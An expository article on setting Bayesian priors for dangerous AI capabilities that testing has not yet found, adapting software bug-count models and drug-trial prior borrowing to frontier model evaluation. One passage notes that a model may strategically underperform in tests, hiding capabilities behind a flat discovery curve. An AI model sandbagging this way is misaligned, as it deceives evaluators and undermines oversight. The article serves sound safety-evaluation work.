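# Setting a prior over capabilities that testing has not yet found in a new frontier AI model

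## What a prior over undiscovered capability is

A prior over undiscovered capability is a probability distribution that describes what evaluators believe a new AI model can do before they test it. Other people can inspect it, and test results change it by a fixed rule. Evaluators try the model on tasks such as finding security holes in software or planning laboratory work, but they have to stop before they have a full list of what it can do. Their conclusions therefore depend on their earlier beliefs as well as on the results. For example, if testing finds two dangerous abilities, an evaluator who expected ten will suspect that the search was poor, while one who expected two will stop looking.

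Software testers have faced a similar problem for decades in estimating how many bugs remain in a program that is about to ship. Their mathematics also applies to AI models, though imperfectly.

### What "undiscovered" means

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that called for research on AI evaluation in 2025, distinguishes techniques that change the model's weights, such as fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), from techniques that change how people use the model. The second group includes better prompts, tools, scaffolding (software that lets a model work through a task in many steps), and larger compute budgets.

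*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites an observation by the evaluation group Apollo Research that models often fail a task with a bare prompt and no tools but succeed with better elicitation. The audit describes a capability claim that doesn't explain the elicitation behind it as "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

Demonstrated capability, meaning what testers have seen a model do under the elicitation tried so far, is a lower bound on what the model can do. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on the governance of offensive AI, argues that developers should publish their figures as lower bounds and disclose the elicitation conditions. Average scores understate capability even more. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) separates average performance from the best case,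 which is what an agent can accomplish with enough resources to get around incidental failures. For example, a run that ends at a CAPTCHA lowers the average success rate but provides no evidence about the ability being tested.

Undiscovered capability is anything a model could do within a stated limit of methods, money and time that nobody has yet seen it do. The definition needs a limit because, with enough further training, a developer could teach the model almost anything, and at some point the result would be a different model. Headroom is the gap between demonstrated capability and what better elicitation within that same limit would show. In a hypothetical example, one team might set the limit at prompting and standard tools for two weeks, and another at fine-tuning with a budget of $200,000 over six months. Both teams could be right even if they reached very different figures for the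 same model's headroom.

The right limit depends on whose efforts the test is meant to represent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers on whether they justify that their elicitation matches what potential attackers would try. One developer whose framework listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use scored 50% on this criterion because it never linked the list to an account of what attackers would do. Open Philanthropy rightly asks for upper bounds on performance "within available budgets", but an evaluator's budget can differ greatly from an attacker's. The mismatch is worst when a developer publishes the model's weights, because outsiders can then keep eliciting capabilities for years and nobody can withdraw the model.

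### Priors and updating

In Bayesian statistics, a probability expresses a degree of belief, which changes with evidence. *Methods and problems of software reliability estimation* (Karanta, 2006) describes the prior probability as the estimate before new data arrive and the posterior probability as the estimate afterwards. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying the prior probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood (the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis were true), then rescaling the results so that they sum to one.

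An example with invented numbers shows how the estimate changes when tests find nothing. Suppose an evaluator gives a 30% chance that a model can carry out a certain cyberattack within the stated limit, and the planned tests have a 60% chance of revealing the capability if it is present. Before testing, the probability that the capability is present but missed is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, and the probability that it is absent is 0.7. If the tests find nothing, the chance that it is present therefore falls to 0.12/0.82, or about 15%. If the tests had only a 10% chance of revealing it, the same result would lower the estimate from 30% to 28%. In the limiting case, as *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) points out, a result that is equally likely under two hypotheses leaves their odds unchanged.

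Evaluators usually care about more than one capability. They want to know how many remain undiscovered, so they need a prior over that number and a formula that relates testing effort to discoveries.

### The Goel-Okumoto model

The formula comes from Goel and Okumoto (1979), in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures*. They supposed that testers find bugs at a rate proportional to the number of bugs still undiscovered. When few remain, they turn up slowly. Write a for the expected total number of bugs, b for the detection rate and Λ(t) for the expected number of discoveries after effort t. Then

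dΛ/dt = b(a − Λ), with Λ(0) = 0,

and the solution is

Λ(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)).

The expected number still undiscovered is the rest, a·e^(−bt). It halves each time the testers put in another 0.69/b units of effort.

The actual count varies around these expectations. Goel and Okumoto gave it a Poisson distribution, which is standard for counts of independent events and has a variance equal to its mean. Soyer (2010), in *Software Reliability*, stresses that the total is also random and that a is only its mean. He also gives the formula a Bayesian interpretation, in which Goel and Okumoto's model results from putting a Poisson prior on N, the fixed but unknown number of bugs in Jelinski and Moranda's 1972 model.

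The formula accurately predicted the number of remaining bugs in one of the datasets that Goel and Okumoto analysed, as Ó Ríordáin (2015) recounts in *Tracking the distribution of bugs across software release versions*. Testers had found 26 bugs by about day 250, when the production phase ended. The best-fitting values were a = 34 and b = 0.00579 per day, so the expected number of remaining bugs was 34 × e^(−1.45), or 8. Later testing found 8 more. The exact match is partly luck, since a Poisson count with mean 8 typically varies by about three in either direction.

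The fit also doesn't show how uncertain a still was after the first 26 bugs. Ó Ríordáin refitted the model by Bayesian methods, with a weak prior on a, and got a 95% range for a of 21 to 75. (The range can start below 26 because a is an expected total, and the real total may exceed it.) With all 34 bugs, the range shrank to between 25 and 48. The early range was wide because a(1 − e^(−bt)) is close to abt early in testing, so the data give an estimate of the product of a and b but hardly any information about either one separately. Many bugs that are hard to find produce the same early record as a few that are easy to find. Testers can tell the two cases apart only when discoveries start to slow down. An evaluator with a deadline may have to decide before then, and so needs a prior to supply the information missing from the test results.

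### The update when the detection rate is known

Suppose for the moment that b is known. Let q = 1 − e^(−bt), the share of bugs that testers should have found by now. Given a, the number of discoveries n has a Poisson distribution with mean aq, and as a function of a its likelihood is proportional to

a^n · e^(−aq).

A convenient prior for a is the gamma distribution, a flexible curve over the positive numbers. Gamma(α, β) has mean α/β, variance α/β² and a density proportional to

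a^(α−1) · e^(−βa).

Multiply the two, as Bayes' rule requires, and the powers and exponents simply add:

a^(α+n−1) · e^(−(β+q)a).

The posterior for a is also a gamma distribution, Gamma(α + n, β + 1 − e^(−bt)). The expected number of capabilities still undiscovered is its mean times e^(−bt).

Suppose evaluators expect about six dangerous capabilities in some domain, based on experience with earlier models, and express this as Gamma(6, 1). They test until bt = 1, so that q = 0.63, and find two. The posterior is Gamma(8, 1.63), with mean 4.9, of which 4.9 × 0.37 = 1.8 should still be undiscovered. The evaluators found fewer than they expected and lowered their estimate of the total, but they still think almost as many remain as they found.

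The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean, α/β, with weight β, and the estimate from the data alone, n/q, with weight q. A complete test campaign has q = 1, the maximum, so β measures the prior's strength in units of complete campaigns. A prior with β = 1 counts as much as one complete campaign, and a prior with β = 4 outweighs any single campaign by at least four to one. That is a lot of weight to give to beliefs about earlier models, and it is easy to give by accident, because a prior with β = 4 and a mean of six doesn't look extreme (its standard deviation is 1.2).

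Even so, a strong prior on a does limited harm if b is right and testing goes on long enough, because the factor e^(−bt) shrinks the remainder whatever a is. In the 1979 dataset, fixing b at 0.00579 and using an almost flat prior on a gives a 95% range of roughly 22 to 48, whereas Ó Ríordáin's fit with b unknown gave a range that reached 75. Treating the detection rate as known therefore hides most of the bad cases. It is safer to put a prior on b as well. *A sequential Bayesian generalization of the Jelinski–Moranda software reliability model* (2006) does this with a gamma distribution for the rate at which each fault comes to light and a negative-binomial prior on the number remaining. A gamma prior on a also implies a negative binomial for the remaining count, so the two approaches are closely related.

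### From faults to capabilities

For an AI model, a in the formula is the expected number of dangerous capabilities present within the stated limit, t is elicitation effort, and b is the chance per unit of effort that testers find a capability that is present. This mapping fails in several ways.

Testers repair bugs once they find them, but a capability stays in the model after its discovery. The same arithmetic still works, because Ó Ríordáin counts only the first report of each bug, and evaluators can likewise count only the first demonstration of each capability. But in software, a·e^(−bt) approximates what is still wrong with the product, whereas in an AI model the hazard also includes everything already found, which someone has to guard against separately. If the developer responds to a finding by training the model further, the old value of a may no longer apply. Bug fixes cause a milder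 version of this problem in software. Ó Ríordáin cites an estimate that about 20% of them create new bugs, and Soyer reviews models that allow for this.

Capabilities also differ enormously in importance, but a count gives a minor trick the same weight as a route to a pathogen. Software engineers sort failures into severity classes and, according to Karanta, usually assume that every fault within a class is equally likely to be discovered. Evaluators could do the same and keep a separate a and b for each class, but they would have very few discoveries from which to estimate them in the class that matters most. Detection rates also vary within a class. *Estimating Software Reliability Using Size-biased Modelling* (2022) notes that bugs vary in size and that testers usually cannot observe the size. The remaining bugs therefore tend to be harder to find than a single b implies.

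The largest difference is that elicitation methods keep improving. Goel and Okumoto's formula holds only if testing effort is constant and the system doesn't change. A new scaffold can suddenly raise b, so that a discovery curve that had flattened turns up again. Whether it also raises a depends on the stated limit. If the limit already allowed such a scaffold, a already included the newly visible capabilities, and testers who thought the flat curve meant the search was nearly finished had overestimated the detection rate. If the scaffold falls outside the limit, a has grown, and the old estimate may have been accurate for a limit that no longer matters. Without a stated limit, nobody can tell which of these happened, and a forecaster can excuse any miss.

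The comparison with software bugs has some smaller weaknesses. A bug is fairly definite, but a model may succeed at a task one time in fifty, so evaluators must decide in advance what success rate counts as having the capability and where one capability ends and the next begins. Models can also underperform strategically in tests, as *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* warns. Such a model would have a detection rate near zero under test conditions while *a* stayed the same, and the flat discovery curve would look just like a finished search. Finally, *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) reports an asymptotic argument that the exact form of the prior on the number of bugs is not crucial so long as that number is relatively large. A browser release with hundreds of bugs meets that condition, but a search for dangerous capabilities that finds two or none does not.

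### What makes an informative prior defensible

An informative prior draws on outside evidence and is narrow enough to affect the conclusion. Because that effect can be large here, evaluators who use one should document its source, argue for exchangeability, check the prior against earlier models held out of the fit, and report how the decision changes under other reasonable priors.

A prior has a documented source if someone else could rebuild it. *Bayesian Inference for Fault Based Software Reliability Models Given Software Metrics Data* (Rodríguez Bernal and Wiper, 2002) estimates the prior mean number of faults from measurements of the software, using a regression that others can rerun and dispute. Ó Ríordáin's prior in the refit above had a weaker source. He centred it on 1.2 times the number of bugs already found, which counts the same bugs once in the prior and again in the likelihood.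 This did little harm because his prior was wide, but evaluators who did the same after finding two capabilities would be assuming that they had already found nearly all of them. Expert judgement is an acceptable source and sometimes the only one, though Karanta, who accepts it, adds that humans are notoriously bad forecasters.

Exchangeability is the judgement that, before seeing the data, one has no reason to treat the members of a group differently. It justifies using earlier models to set a prior for the new one. Soyer describes work in which he and a colleague treated the failure rates at successive stages of testing as exchangeable because it was often "not possible to assign a pattern" to them. AI models do show a pattern, since newer ones tend to be more capable, so raw counts of capabilities are not exchangeable across generations. A narrower quantity might be exchangeable, such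 as the share of a model's capabilities that testers missed in the first month, or each model's distance from the trend. Evaluators have to justify whichever quantity they pick. Karanta is pessimistic about the parallel inference in software, writing that even minor differences in code can mean large differences in behaviour, so experience with other software is "of very limited use at best".

Evaluators can test such arguments by holding out earlier models one at a time. They fit the prior without one model, forecast that model's discoveries, and compare the forecast with what was found. A result that would be very surprising if the prior were right is called prior-data conflict, and it is a reason to distrust the prior before using it on a new model. The check is coarse. With five earlier models, 90% ranges that cover the truth only 70% of the time would still pass all five comparisons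 with a probability of about 17%. The comparison will also tend to make priors that are too low look more accurate than they are, because what people have found in an old model is only a lower bound on what it can do.

Wiper and Wilson (2003), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Beta Testing*, estimated the number of faults in a piece of software under several reasonable priors. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), the assessor states only how likely the failure probability is to lie in each of several intervals, and the method finds the most pessimistic answer among all the priors that fit those statements. Even a small table can show roughly how much an estimate depends on its assumptions. The one below continues the invented example, in which the evaluators found two capabilities, and gives the expected number still undiscovered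 at the detection rate they assumed and at half that rate.

| Prior on a | Mean before testing | Still undiscovered if bt = 1 | Still undiscovered if bt = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma(24, 4) | 6 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| Gamma(6, 1) | 6 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Gamma(0.6, 0.1) | 6 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| Gamma(1, 1) | 1 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

Suppose the evaluators had decided in advance to stop testing once they expected fewer than one capability to remain. They could stop only under the low prior with the faster detection rate. Among the priors with mean six, a fortyfold difference in β changes the expected number remaining by less than one, while halving the detection rate b raises it by at least 1.5. In this example, the evaluators would do better to spend their next week measuring the detection rate than debating how confident to be in a mean of six.

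## Undiscovered bugs in a new software release, estimated from earlier releases

A team about to ship a new version of a program has few bug reports for that version and many for earlier ones. In his thesis at Trinity College Dublin, Ó Ríordáin studied how to use the old reports, with data from Mozilla's Firefox browser. Evaluators of a new AI model face much the same problem, but they may have four or five releases to learn from, while he had more than twenty.

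### The Firefox data

In 2011 Mozilla began releasing a new version of Firefox about every six weeks. Anyone can report a bug in its public database. Ó Ríordáin took a snapshot of the database from 18 July 2013 and removed duplicates, rejected reports and requests for new features. That left 10,420 bugs, of which only 1,959 were labelled with a version. The labelled counts rose from 42 for version 5 to 135 for version 17.

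Goel and Okumoto's formula assumes constant testing effort, but the effort on Firefox varies widely. Most people who reported a bug reported just one, while one person reported 420. Thousands of people use a new version before its release. Within days of release, tens and then hundreds of millions use it, and they move to the next version when it arrives six weeks later. The discovery curves often bend at these dates, which amounts to a change in the detection rate b, but Ó Ríordáin fitted a single b to each release. His values are therefore averages over very different periods.

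### Three ways to use earlier releases

Ó Ríordáin fitted the formula in three ways. In his independent model, each release has its own a and b, and the other releases tell us nothing about them. In his cumulative model, all releases share one a and one b, and the posterior after each release becomes the prior for the next. The hierarchical model lies between these extremes. It has four steps:

1. The bugs in release k follow Goel and Okumoto's formula with that release's own values, a_k and b_k.
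2. The values come from shared distributions: log a_k is normal with centre μ_a and standard deviation σ_a, and log b_k is normal with centre μ_b and standard deviation σ_b.
3. The centres and spreads are also unknown, so they get a prior of their own.
4. Bayes' rule then estimates everything together. If t_k stands for the discovery times in release k, the posterior is proportional to

p(μ_a, σ_a, μ_b, σ_b) × ∏ p(t_k | a_k, b_k) · p(a_k | μ_a, σ_a) · p(b_k | μ_b, σ_b),

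where the product runs over the releases.

The spreads σ_a and σ_b determine how much the estimates for each release depend on data from the others. If the spreads are close to zero, all releases have nearly the same values, as in the cumulative model. If they are very large, each release is estimated almost entirely from its own data. The model estimates the spreads from the data, and the result falls between these extremes, which is called partial pooling.

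A simplified version shows the weights. Suppose a release's own bugs give an estimate of log a with standard error s. The pooled estimate is then roughly

w × (own estimate) + (1 − w) × (group centre), with w = σ²/(σ² + s²).

If σ is 0.4 (an invented value), a thoroughly tested release might have s = 0.2, which gives its own data 80% of the weight, while a barely tested one might have s = 0.8, which gives its own data 20%. An untested release has no data, so its estimate is the same as the group's.

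Ó Ríordáin warns that completely uninformative priors on the centres and spreads in step 3 can leave the statistical model without a valid posterior, even though the output looks reasonable. This matters more for AI evaluators than it did for him, because a handful of earlier AI models provides little information about a spread.

### What the fits showed

Ó Ríordáin compared the models using Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one model than under another. The factor was about 10^240 for the hierarchical model over the independent one, and about 10^1311 for the cumulative model over the hierarchical one. He reads this as very strong evidence that a single pair of values underlies every release, but advises caution because Bayes factors are hard to estimate from simulations.

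The labelled counts make that conclusion hard to believe. If every release had the same a, and people had found nearly all the bugs, the counts for versions 5 to 18 would typically fall within about ten of their mean of 90, but they range from 41 to 135. Differences in testing time can't explain that spread, because the oldest releases have the lowest counts even though people had the longest time to find their bugs.

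The problem may lie in how Ó Ríordáin fitted the cumulative model. The code printed in the thesis appears to combine the bugs from all releases so far into one stream. If so, the model's parameter *a* is a running total that grows with every release, and doesn't measure how many bugs a single release contains. From version 19 onwards, the estimates of *a* clustered near the upper limit he set, 15,000, which is more than seven times the number of labelled bugs in the whole dataset. He acknowledges the poor fit but keeps his conclusion. He also calculated the Bayes factors with a harmonic mean, a method in which a few extreme draws can dominate the result. I would trust the counts over the Bayes factors.

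The same counts show that the fourteen releases provide little information about the next one. Their variance is about 1,230, of which Poisson scatter accounts for 90 and real differences between releases account for the rest. A gamma prior with the same mean and the same real spread has β of about 0.08, so it carries less information than a tenth of one complete test campaign. Pooling the fourteen releases completely would give the same mean of 90 but β = 14, because it treats each old release as a repeat measurement of the new one.

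A wide prior can still help early in testing. If the detection rate is known, a prior with β = 0.08 supplies about 60% of the weight in the estimate of a when testers have found 5% of a release's bugs, and 7% by the end of a complete test campaign.

The estimates for individual releases became much less certain from version 19 onwards. Ó Ríordáin says he cannot explain this, but short records are probably part of the reason. Version 19 had been out for five months at the time of the snapshot, and versions 23 to 25 had not yet come out. The discovery curves from version 19 onwards had had little time to flatten, so the data could hardly separate a from b.

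The missing version labels affect the estimates even more. Ó Ríordáin assigned the 8,461 unlabelled bugs to versions at random, with probabilities based on the assumption that people report most of a version's bugs near its release date. He checked the method by hiding some of the known labels and predicting them. The predictions mostly scored between 0.05 and 0.2, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. He calls them "far from perfect" but genuine. Adding the unlabelled bugs raised the mean estimate of *a* for one release from about 121 to about 1,606.

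AI evaluators have a similar attribution problem when someone uses a new scaffold to get an old model to do something new. They need to apply the same stated limit on what counts to every predecessor, or the prior will reflect changes in how they counted.

### Forecasting a release that nobody has tested

The hierarchical model gives a forecast for a new release before any testing. Each simulation draws a centre and a spread from their posterior, draws the new release's a and b from the distribution they define, and then draws a bug count using Goel and Okumoto's formula. Many simulations together give the predictive distribution, which includes the random variation in counts, the differences between releases, and the uncertainty about the centre and spread. With data from many earlier releases, the uncertainty about the centre and spread shrinks, but the differences between releases remain.

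This forecast treats the releases as exchangeable, so their order carries no information. Ó Ríordáin himself writes that exchangeability "clearly" fails for time series, and successive releases are a time series. One remedy is to let the centre move:

log a_k = μ + γx_k + ε_k.

Here x_k is the release number, or some other measure such as the amount of new code, γ is the trend, and ε_k is the release's distance from the trend. Only the ε_k now have to be exchangeable. Alternatively, log a_k can be modeled as log a_(k−1) plus a random step, which lets the level drift without assuming that growth will continue.

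The table below uses Ó Ríordáin's labelled counts to compare these approaches roughly. It shows how well each would have forecast the counts for versions 10 to 18 from those of earlier versions alone.

| Forecast for the next version | Average error, in bugs | Direction of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all earlier versions | 40 | Too low all nine times |
| Straight-line trend in the log counts | 30 | Too high for each of the last six |
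| Count for the previous version | 25 | Too low five times, too high four |

The mean doesn't account for growth, and the trend line keeps rising after growth has stopped. The previous version's count does best here, but the comparison makes it look more accurate than it would have been in practice. All the counts date from July 2013, and a forecaster working when a new version came out would have had only part of the previous version's record. The comparison also covers only the bugs that people found and labelled, which are fewer than those present.

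Between versions 5 and 18, the log of the bug count typically moved by about 0.28 from one version to the next, or roughly 30% in the count itself. Starting from version 18's count of 124, the random-step model gives a 95% range of about 72 to 215 for version 19. People had logged 126 bugs by the snapshot, which is within the range, but the count was unlikely to fall outside a range that wide.

The amount of new code would not have helped much to predict the number of bugs. Version 14 changed 16,835 files and had 118 labelled bugs, while version 17 changed 1,051 files and had 135. Across versions 5 to 18, the correlation between files changed and labelled bugs is only about 0.2. An obvious measure of how much a product has changed can therefore be a poor predictor of what testers will find, so AI evaluators should check measures such as training compute against their own records before relying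 on them.

Gerasimov, in *Estimation of Parameters for S-shaped Software Reliability Growth Models*, also uses data from earlier releases, because the formula needs failure data that don't exist until testing has gone on for some time. His curve is S-shaped, so discoveries start slowly and then speed up. That may suit AI evaluations in which testers need a few weeks to learn how to work with a model. His data cover three consecutive releases of an industrial product, so they allow at most two forecasts from earlier releases.

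### An illustration with four predecessors

Suppose a developer has released four earlier models. After the developer finished testing each one, people found 3 further dangerous capabilities in the first model, 5 in the second, 4 in the third and 12 in the fourth. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that people searched each model equally hard.

The four models had a mean of 6 late discoveries, with a sample variance of 16.7. If they all had the same expected number of late discoveries, *a*, Poisson scatter would give a variance of about 6. The remaining 10.7 is the estimated variance of *a* between models. A gamma distribution with mean 6 and variance 10.7 has β = 6/10.7 = 0.56 and α = 6 × 0.56 = 3.4, so the prior on *a* for the new model is roughly Gamma(3.4, 0.56).

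Partial pooling also changes the estimates for the old models. Each model's own count gets a weight of 1/(1 + 0.56) = 64%, and the group mean gets the rest. The estimates become 4.1, 5.4, 4.7 and 9.8. The fourth estimate changes most because that model's count is furthest from the mean.

Without the fourth model, the other three have a mean of 4 and a variance of 1, which is less than Poisson scatter alone would produce. The estimated variance between models is therefore zero, and the prior puts all its weight on a = 4. The table compares the two priors. The last row is for the case where evaluators then search the new model until bt = 1 and find nine capabilities.

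| | All four models | Without the fourth |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of a | 6 | 4 |
| Standard deviation of a | 3.3 | 0 |
| 90% range for the number present | 1 to 14 | 1 to 8 |
| Chance of 12 or more | 10% | 0.1% |
| Expected number left after finding nine | 3.8 | 1.5 |

The prior's entire width comes from the fourth model. Without that model, the prior would have no spread, and evaluators would have given odds of about a thousand to one against its result. They would also learn nothing about how many capabilities remain by testing the new model, because their estimate would be 1.5 whether they found nine or none.

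Part of the problem is that matching moments treats the estimated spread as exact. Three similar counts are weak evidence that models don't differ. Even with four counts, the spread is very uncertain. If the counts were normally distributed, the 95% range for their variance would run from about 5 to more than 200. A full hierarchical model includes this uncertainty in the forecast, but with so few counts, the forecast depends heavily on the prior for the spread.

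The order of the counts also affects the forecast. Fitting a straight line to the logs of all four counts gives a forecast of about 14 for the new model, compared with 6 if the counts are treated as exchangeable. The same method applied to only the first three would have predicted about 5 for the fourth, which was 12. Four counts are too few to tell whether the 12 was the start of rapid growth, a single unusual model, or the result of a more thorough search.

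### Faults that are harder to find

So far, every bug in a release has had the same detection rate. Jelinski and Moranda's 1972 model makes the same assumption. It supposes that a program starts with N faults, and that after testers have found and fixed i − 1 of them, failures occur at the rate

φ × [N − (i − 1)].

Each fault contributes the same amount, φ, so fixing any one of them improves the program equally.

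The model's predictions are often badly wrong. *A Bayesian modification to the Jelinski-Moranda software reliability growth model* (1987) tested whether the usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, was the cause. The Bayesian version sometimes did better, but both versions tended to be too optimistic. According to the paper, the cause is probably an implausible assumption that both versions share, and either one should be used only with great caution. The most likely candidate is the assumption that every bug has the same detection rate, because it would bias predictions toward optimism.

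Testers tend to find the easy faults first. Ghosh, Chakraborty and Dey (2024), in *Size biased Multinomial Modelling of detection data in Software testing*, describe a program as a tree of branching paths. Many inputs pass through a fault near the trunk, so testers find it early, but few inputs reach a fault on a remote branch. As testing goes on, more of the remaining faults are remote ones and discoveries slow down. A model that assumes every fault is equally likely to be found attributes this slowdown to a lack of remaining faults, and so underestimates how many are left.

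Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose the average detection rate is 0.25 per week. If all faults have that rate, the share still undiscovered after 8 weeks is e^(−0.25 × 8) = e^(−2), or 13.5%. Now let the rates vary between faults, following a gamma distribution with shape k = 0.5 and scale θ = 0.5 (Gamma(0.5, 2) in the notation used for a). The mean is still kθ = 0.25, but the share undiscovered after time t is the average of e^(−bt) over all the faults, which is

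(1 + θt)^(−k).

After 8 weeks this is 5^(−0.5), or about 45%. Getting down to 13.5% would take about 107 weeks.

The evaluators would have trouble noticing this. If there are 20 capabilities with these unequal rates, testers will have found 8.5 on average after 4 weeks and 11.1 after 8. A curve with equal rates fits both points exactly, with a = 12.2 and b = 0.29. The fitted detection rate is close to the true average, and the curve seems to be levelling off. It implies that about one capability remains, when about nine do. Eight more weeks of testing would find 2.3 more on average, compared with the 1.1 the curve predicts, and random variation could easily hide that difference.

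People may have spent years searching an earlier AI model, and the dates of their discoveries show how long the tail is. More weeks of testing the new model can't show this. A hierarchical statistical model can estimate the shape k from the earlier records and apply it to the new AI model. If testers have had the new model for only two months, this estimate of k may be more useful than the earlier models' average count.

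*Estimating Software Reliability Using Size-biased Modelling* allows some faults to be easier to find than others. It gives fault i a size S_i, the number of inputs that will pass through it over the software's lifetime, and sets the chance that one test input finds it at 1 − (1 − r)^(S_i), where r is the same for all faults. In simulations with 200 faults, the method recovered the main quantities with accuracy the paper calls satisfactory. However, the simulated data came from the kind of model being fitted, so the simulations tested the calculations more than the assumptions.

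The prior on fault size then matters. Ghosh and colleagues, who applied a related model to flight software from India's space agency, draw each fault's average size from a gamma distribution with shape 50 and rate 0.5. They describe this prior as non-informative because its variance is high. The variance is 200, but the mean is 100, so the standard deviation is only 14% of the mean. Another layer of their model adds more variation, but this part of the prior still assumes a small spread of sizes relative to their mean, and that relative spread determines how many hard faults remain.

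Both papers argue that the total size of the remaining faults matters more than their number, since a fault that almost no input reaches will rarely cause a failure. This is reasonable for ordinary software, whose users tend to follow the same paths as its testers, but it is less reassuring for dangerous AI capabilities. An attacker may look for inputs that ordinary users never try, and needs to find a working method only once. Evaluators should therefore still estimate the number of hard-to-find capabilities, even if ordinary use would almost never reveal them.

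### Whether model generations are exchangeable

Successive versions of Firefox are about as similar as successive products get, because they share most of their code, many of the same people work on them, and they come out six weeks apart. Even so, the mean of earlier versions was too low in all nine forecasts. Generations of AI models differ more than Firefox versions do, especially when the developer changes its training methods.

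Suppose the developer trained the first three of the four predecessors in the same way but added large-scale reinforcement learning on coding tasks for the fourth. Someone who knew this beforehand would have had a reason to treat the fourth model differently, so the four were never exchangeable. The prior with a mean of 6 therefore averages two different groups and doesn't describe either one. If the new model uses the fourth model's training methods, the only comparable count is 12, and one count is not enough to estimate how much such models vary.

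An evaluator could use a mixture instead, with probability w that the new model resembles the fourth and 1 − w that it resembles the first three. The prior mean is then 4 + 8w, which is 8 if w is 0.5 and 11.2 if w is 0.9. The evaluator can't estimate w from the four counts and has to base it on knowledge of how the developer trained the models, which outside evaluators may not have.

If the new model uses a method that no predecessor used, the evaluator can't tell from the old counts how much the change matters. The evaluator can add a term for the change to the equation for log a, with a spread based on judgement. A standard deviation of 0.7 means that a change of method typically doubles or halves the expected number of late discoveries. With that term alone, an estimate of 6 has a 95% range of about 1.5 to 24.

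When the training method changes, the share of capabilities that testers miss in their first month may change less than the counts do, because it depends partly on testers' habits, which may change more slowly than the models. But if the new method produces a model that does its best work over long runs with many tools, testers who keep using short prompts will miss a larger share than before. Giving less weight to data from old models, as statisticians do with data from earlier patients in drug trials, would widen the prior but leave its mean roughly where it was. That mean is too low if the new method makes models more capable.

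## How drug trials limit the weight of earlier data

Companies that test new drugs often know a lot about how patients on a placebo will do before a trial begins, because earlier trials gave placebos to similar patients. If they count those earlier results as evidence, fewer new patients have to take a placebo. But the earlier patients may differ from the new ones, and a company may pick the earlier trials that suit it. Statisticians have worked out how to discount earlier data and how to report the weight that remains. Evaluators who base a prior on earlier AI models could use the same methods, with one important change.

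### A trial with six placebo patients

Secukinumab is an antibody for ankylosing spondylitis, a chronic inflammatory disease of the spine. In *Anti-interleukin-17A monoclonal antibody secukinumab in treatment of ankylosing spondylitis*, Baeten, Baraliakos and colleagues (2013) gave it to 24 patients and a placebo to only 6, then counted how many in each group had improved by a standard amount after six weeks. A traditional design would have had 24 patients in each group, according to a case study by Schmidli and Weber (2018). Data from eight earlier trials made up for the smaller placebo group.

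*Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian Evidence Synthesis Tools* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2021) lists the placebo results of those trials. Overall, 127 of 513 patients responded (25%), but the rate ranged from 9 of 78 in one trial (12%) to 19 of 51 in another (37%). With this much variation, the new trial's placebo rate could easily differ from the average. Baeten and colleagues allowed for this with a hierarchical model, the kind of partial pooling that Ó Ríordáin used for Firefox, and used its forecast for a new trial as their prior.

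They wrote the prior as a beta distribution, a standard curve for proportions. If θ is the placebo response rate, Beta(11, 32) has a density proportional to

θ^10 · (1 − θ)^31.

The Beta(11, 32) prior for the placebo response rate has a mean of 11/43, or 26%. If r of n new placebo patients respond, the posterior is Beta(11 + r, 32 + n − r), so the prior has the same effect as data from 43 earlier patients, 11 of whom responded. For the drug, Baeten and colleagues used a prior equivalent to only one and a half patients.

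In the analysis, 14 of the 23 drug patients and 1 of the 6 placebo patients responded. The analysis excluded one other drug patient because of a dosing error. The estimated response rates were 59% for the drug and 24% for placebo. The probability that the drug was better was 99.8%, above the trial's threshold for success of 95%.

The borrowed patients didn't change whether this trial passed, but they could have. If the placebo group had started from the same weak prior as the drug group, the probability that the drug was better would have been about 98%, which still passes. If two placebo patients had responded, the probability would have been about 90% with the weak prior, a failure, but still more than 99% with the borrowed data. Once 14 of 23 patients had responded to the drug, no result in the placebo group could have made the trial fail, because the planned analysis would have given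 a probability of about 98% even if all six placebo patients had responded.

That would be reasonable if the prior were right, because a placebo rate near 100% would then be practically impossible. But a trial includes its own placebo group partly to find out whether its patients differ from earlier ones, and this trial's group was too small to outweigh the prior.

Later trials supported the conclusion about the drug. A meta-analysis, *Efficacy and safety of IL-17 inhibitors for the treatment of ankylosing spondylitis*, found response rates of 58.4% on secukinumab and 35.7% on placebo. The placebo rate was higher than the prior's mean of 26%, but the later trials measured response at week 16, so they aren't a clean test of a prior for week 6.

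### Effective sample size

The 43 patients are the prior's effective sample size, the number of observations that would carry as much information as the prior. For a Beta(α, β) prior, it is α + β. For the gamma prior on capability counts, it is the parameter β, measured in complete test campaigns.

Weber and colleagues rebuilt the prior from the eight trials and got an effective sample size of about 36, so roughly fourteen old patients provide as much information as one new patient. They attribute the loss to differences between the trials. Enrolling more patients in the same eight trials would not have helped much, because the uncertainty about how a ninth trial might differ would remain.

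The effective sample size also depends on the method used to calculate it. The rebuilt prior has a mean of 26% and a standard deviation of 8.7 percentage points, and a single beta distribution with those values is equivalent to data from only about 25 patients. Anyone who reports an effective sample size should therefore name the method.

### Power priors

A simpler way to discount old data is the power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen described in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models* (2000). It raises the likelihood of the old data, D₀, to a power δ between 0 and 1:

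p(θ | D₀, δ) ∝ L(θ | D₀)^δ × p₀(θ),

where p₀ is the prior from before the old data. If δ is 1, each old patient counts as much as a new one, and if δ is 0, the old data count for nothing.

With 127 responders, 386 non-responders and a p₀ that carries almost no weight, the result is Beta(127δ, 386δ), which has an effective sample size of 513δ. Setting δ to 0.084 gives Beta(10.7, 32.4), almost exactly the prior that Baeten and colleagues used. They derived the discount from the variation between the eight trials, whereas someone using a power prior has to choose δ and justify the choice.

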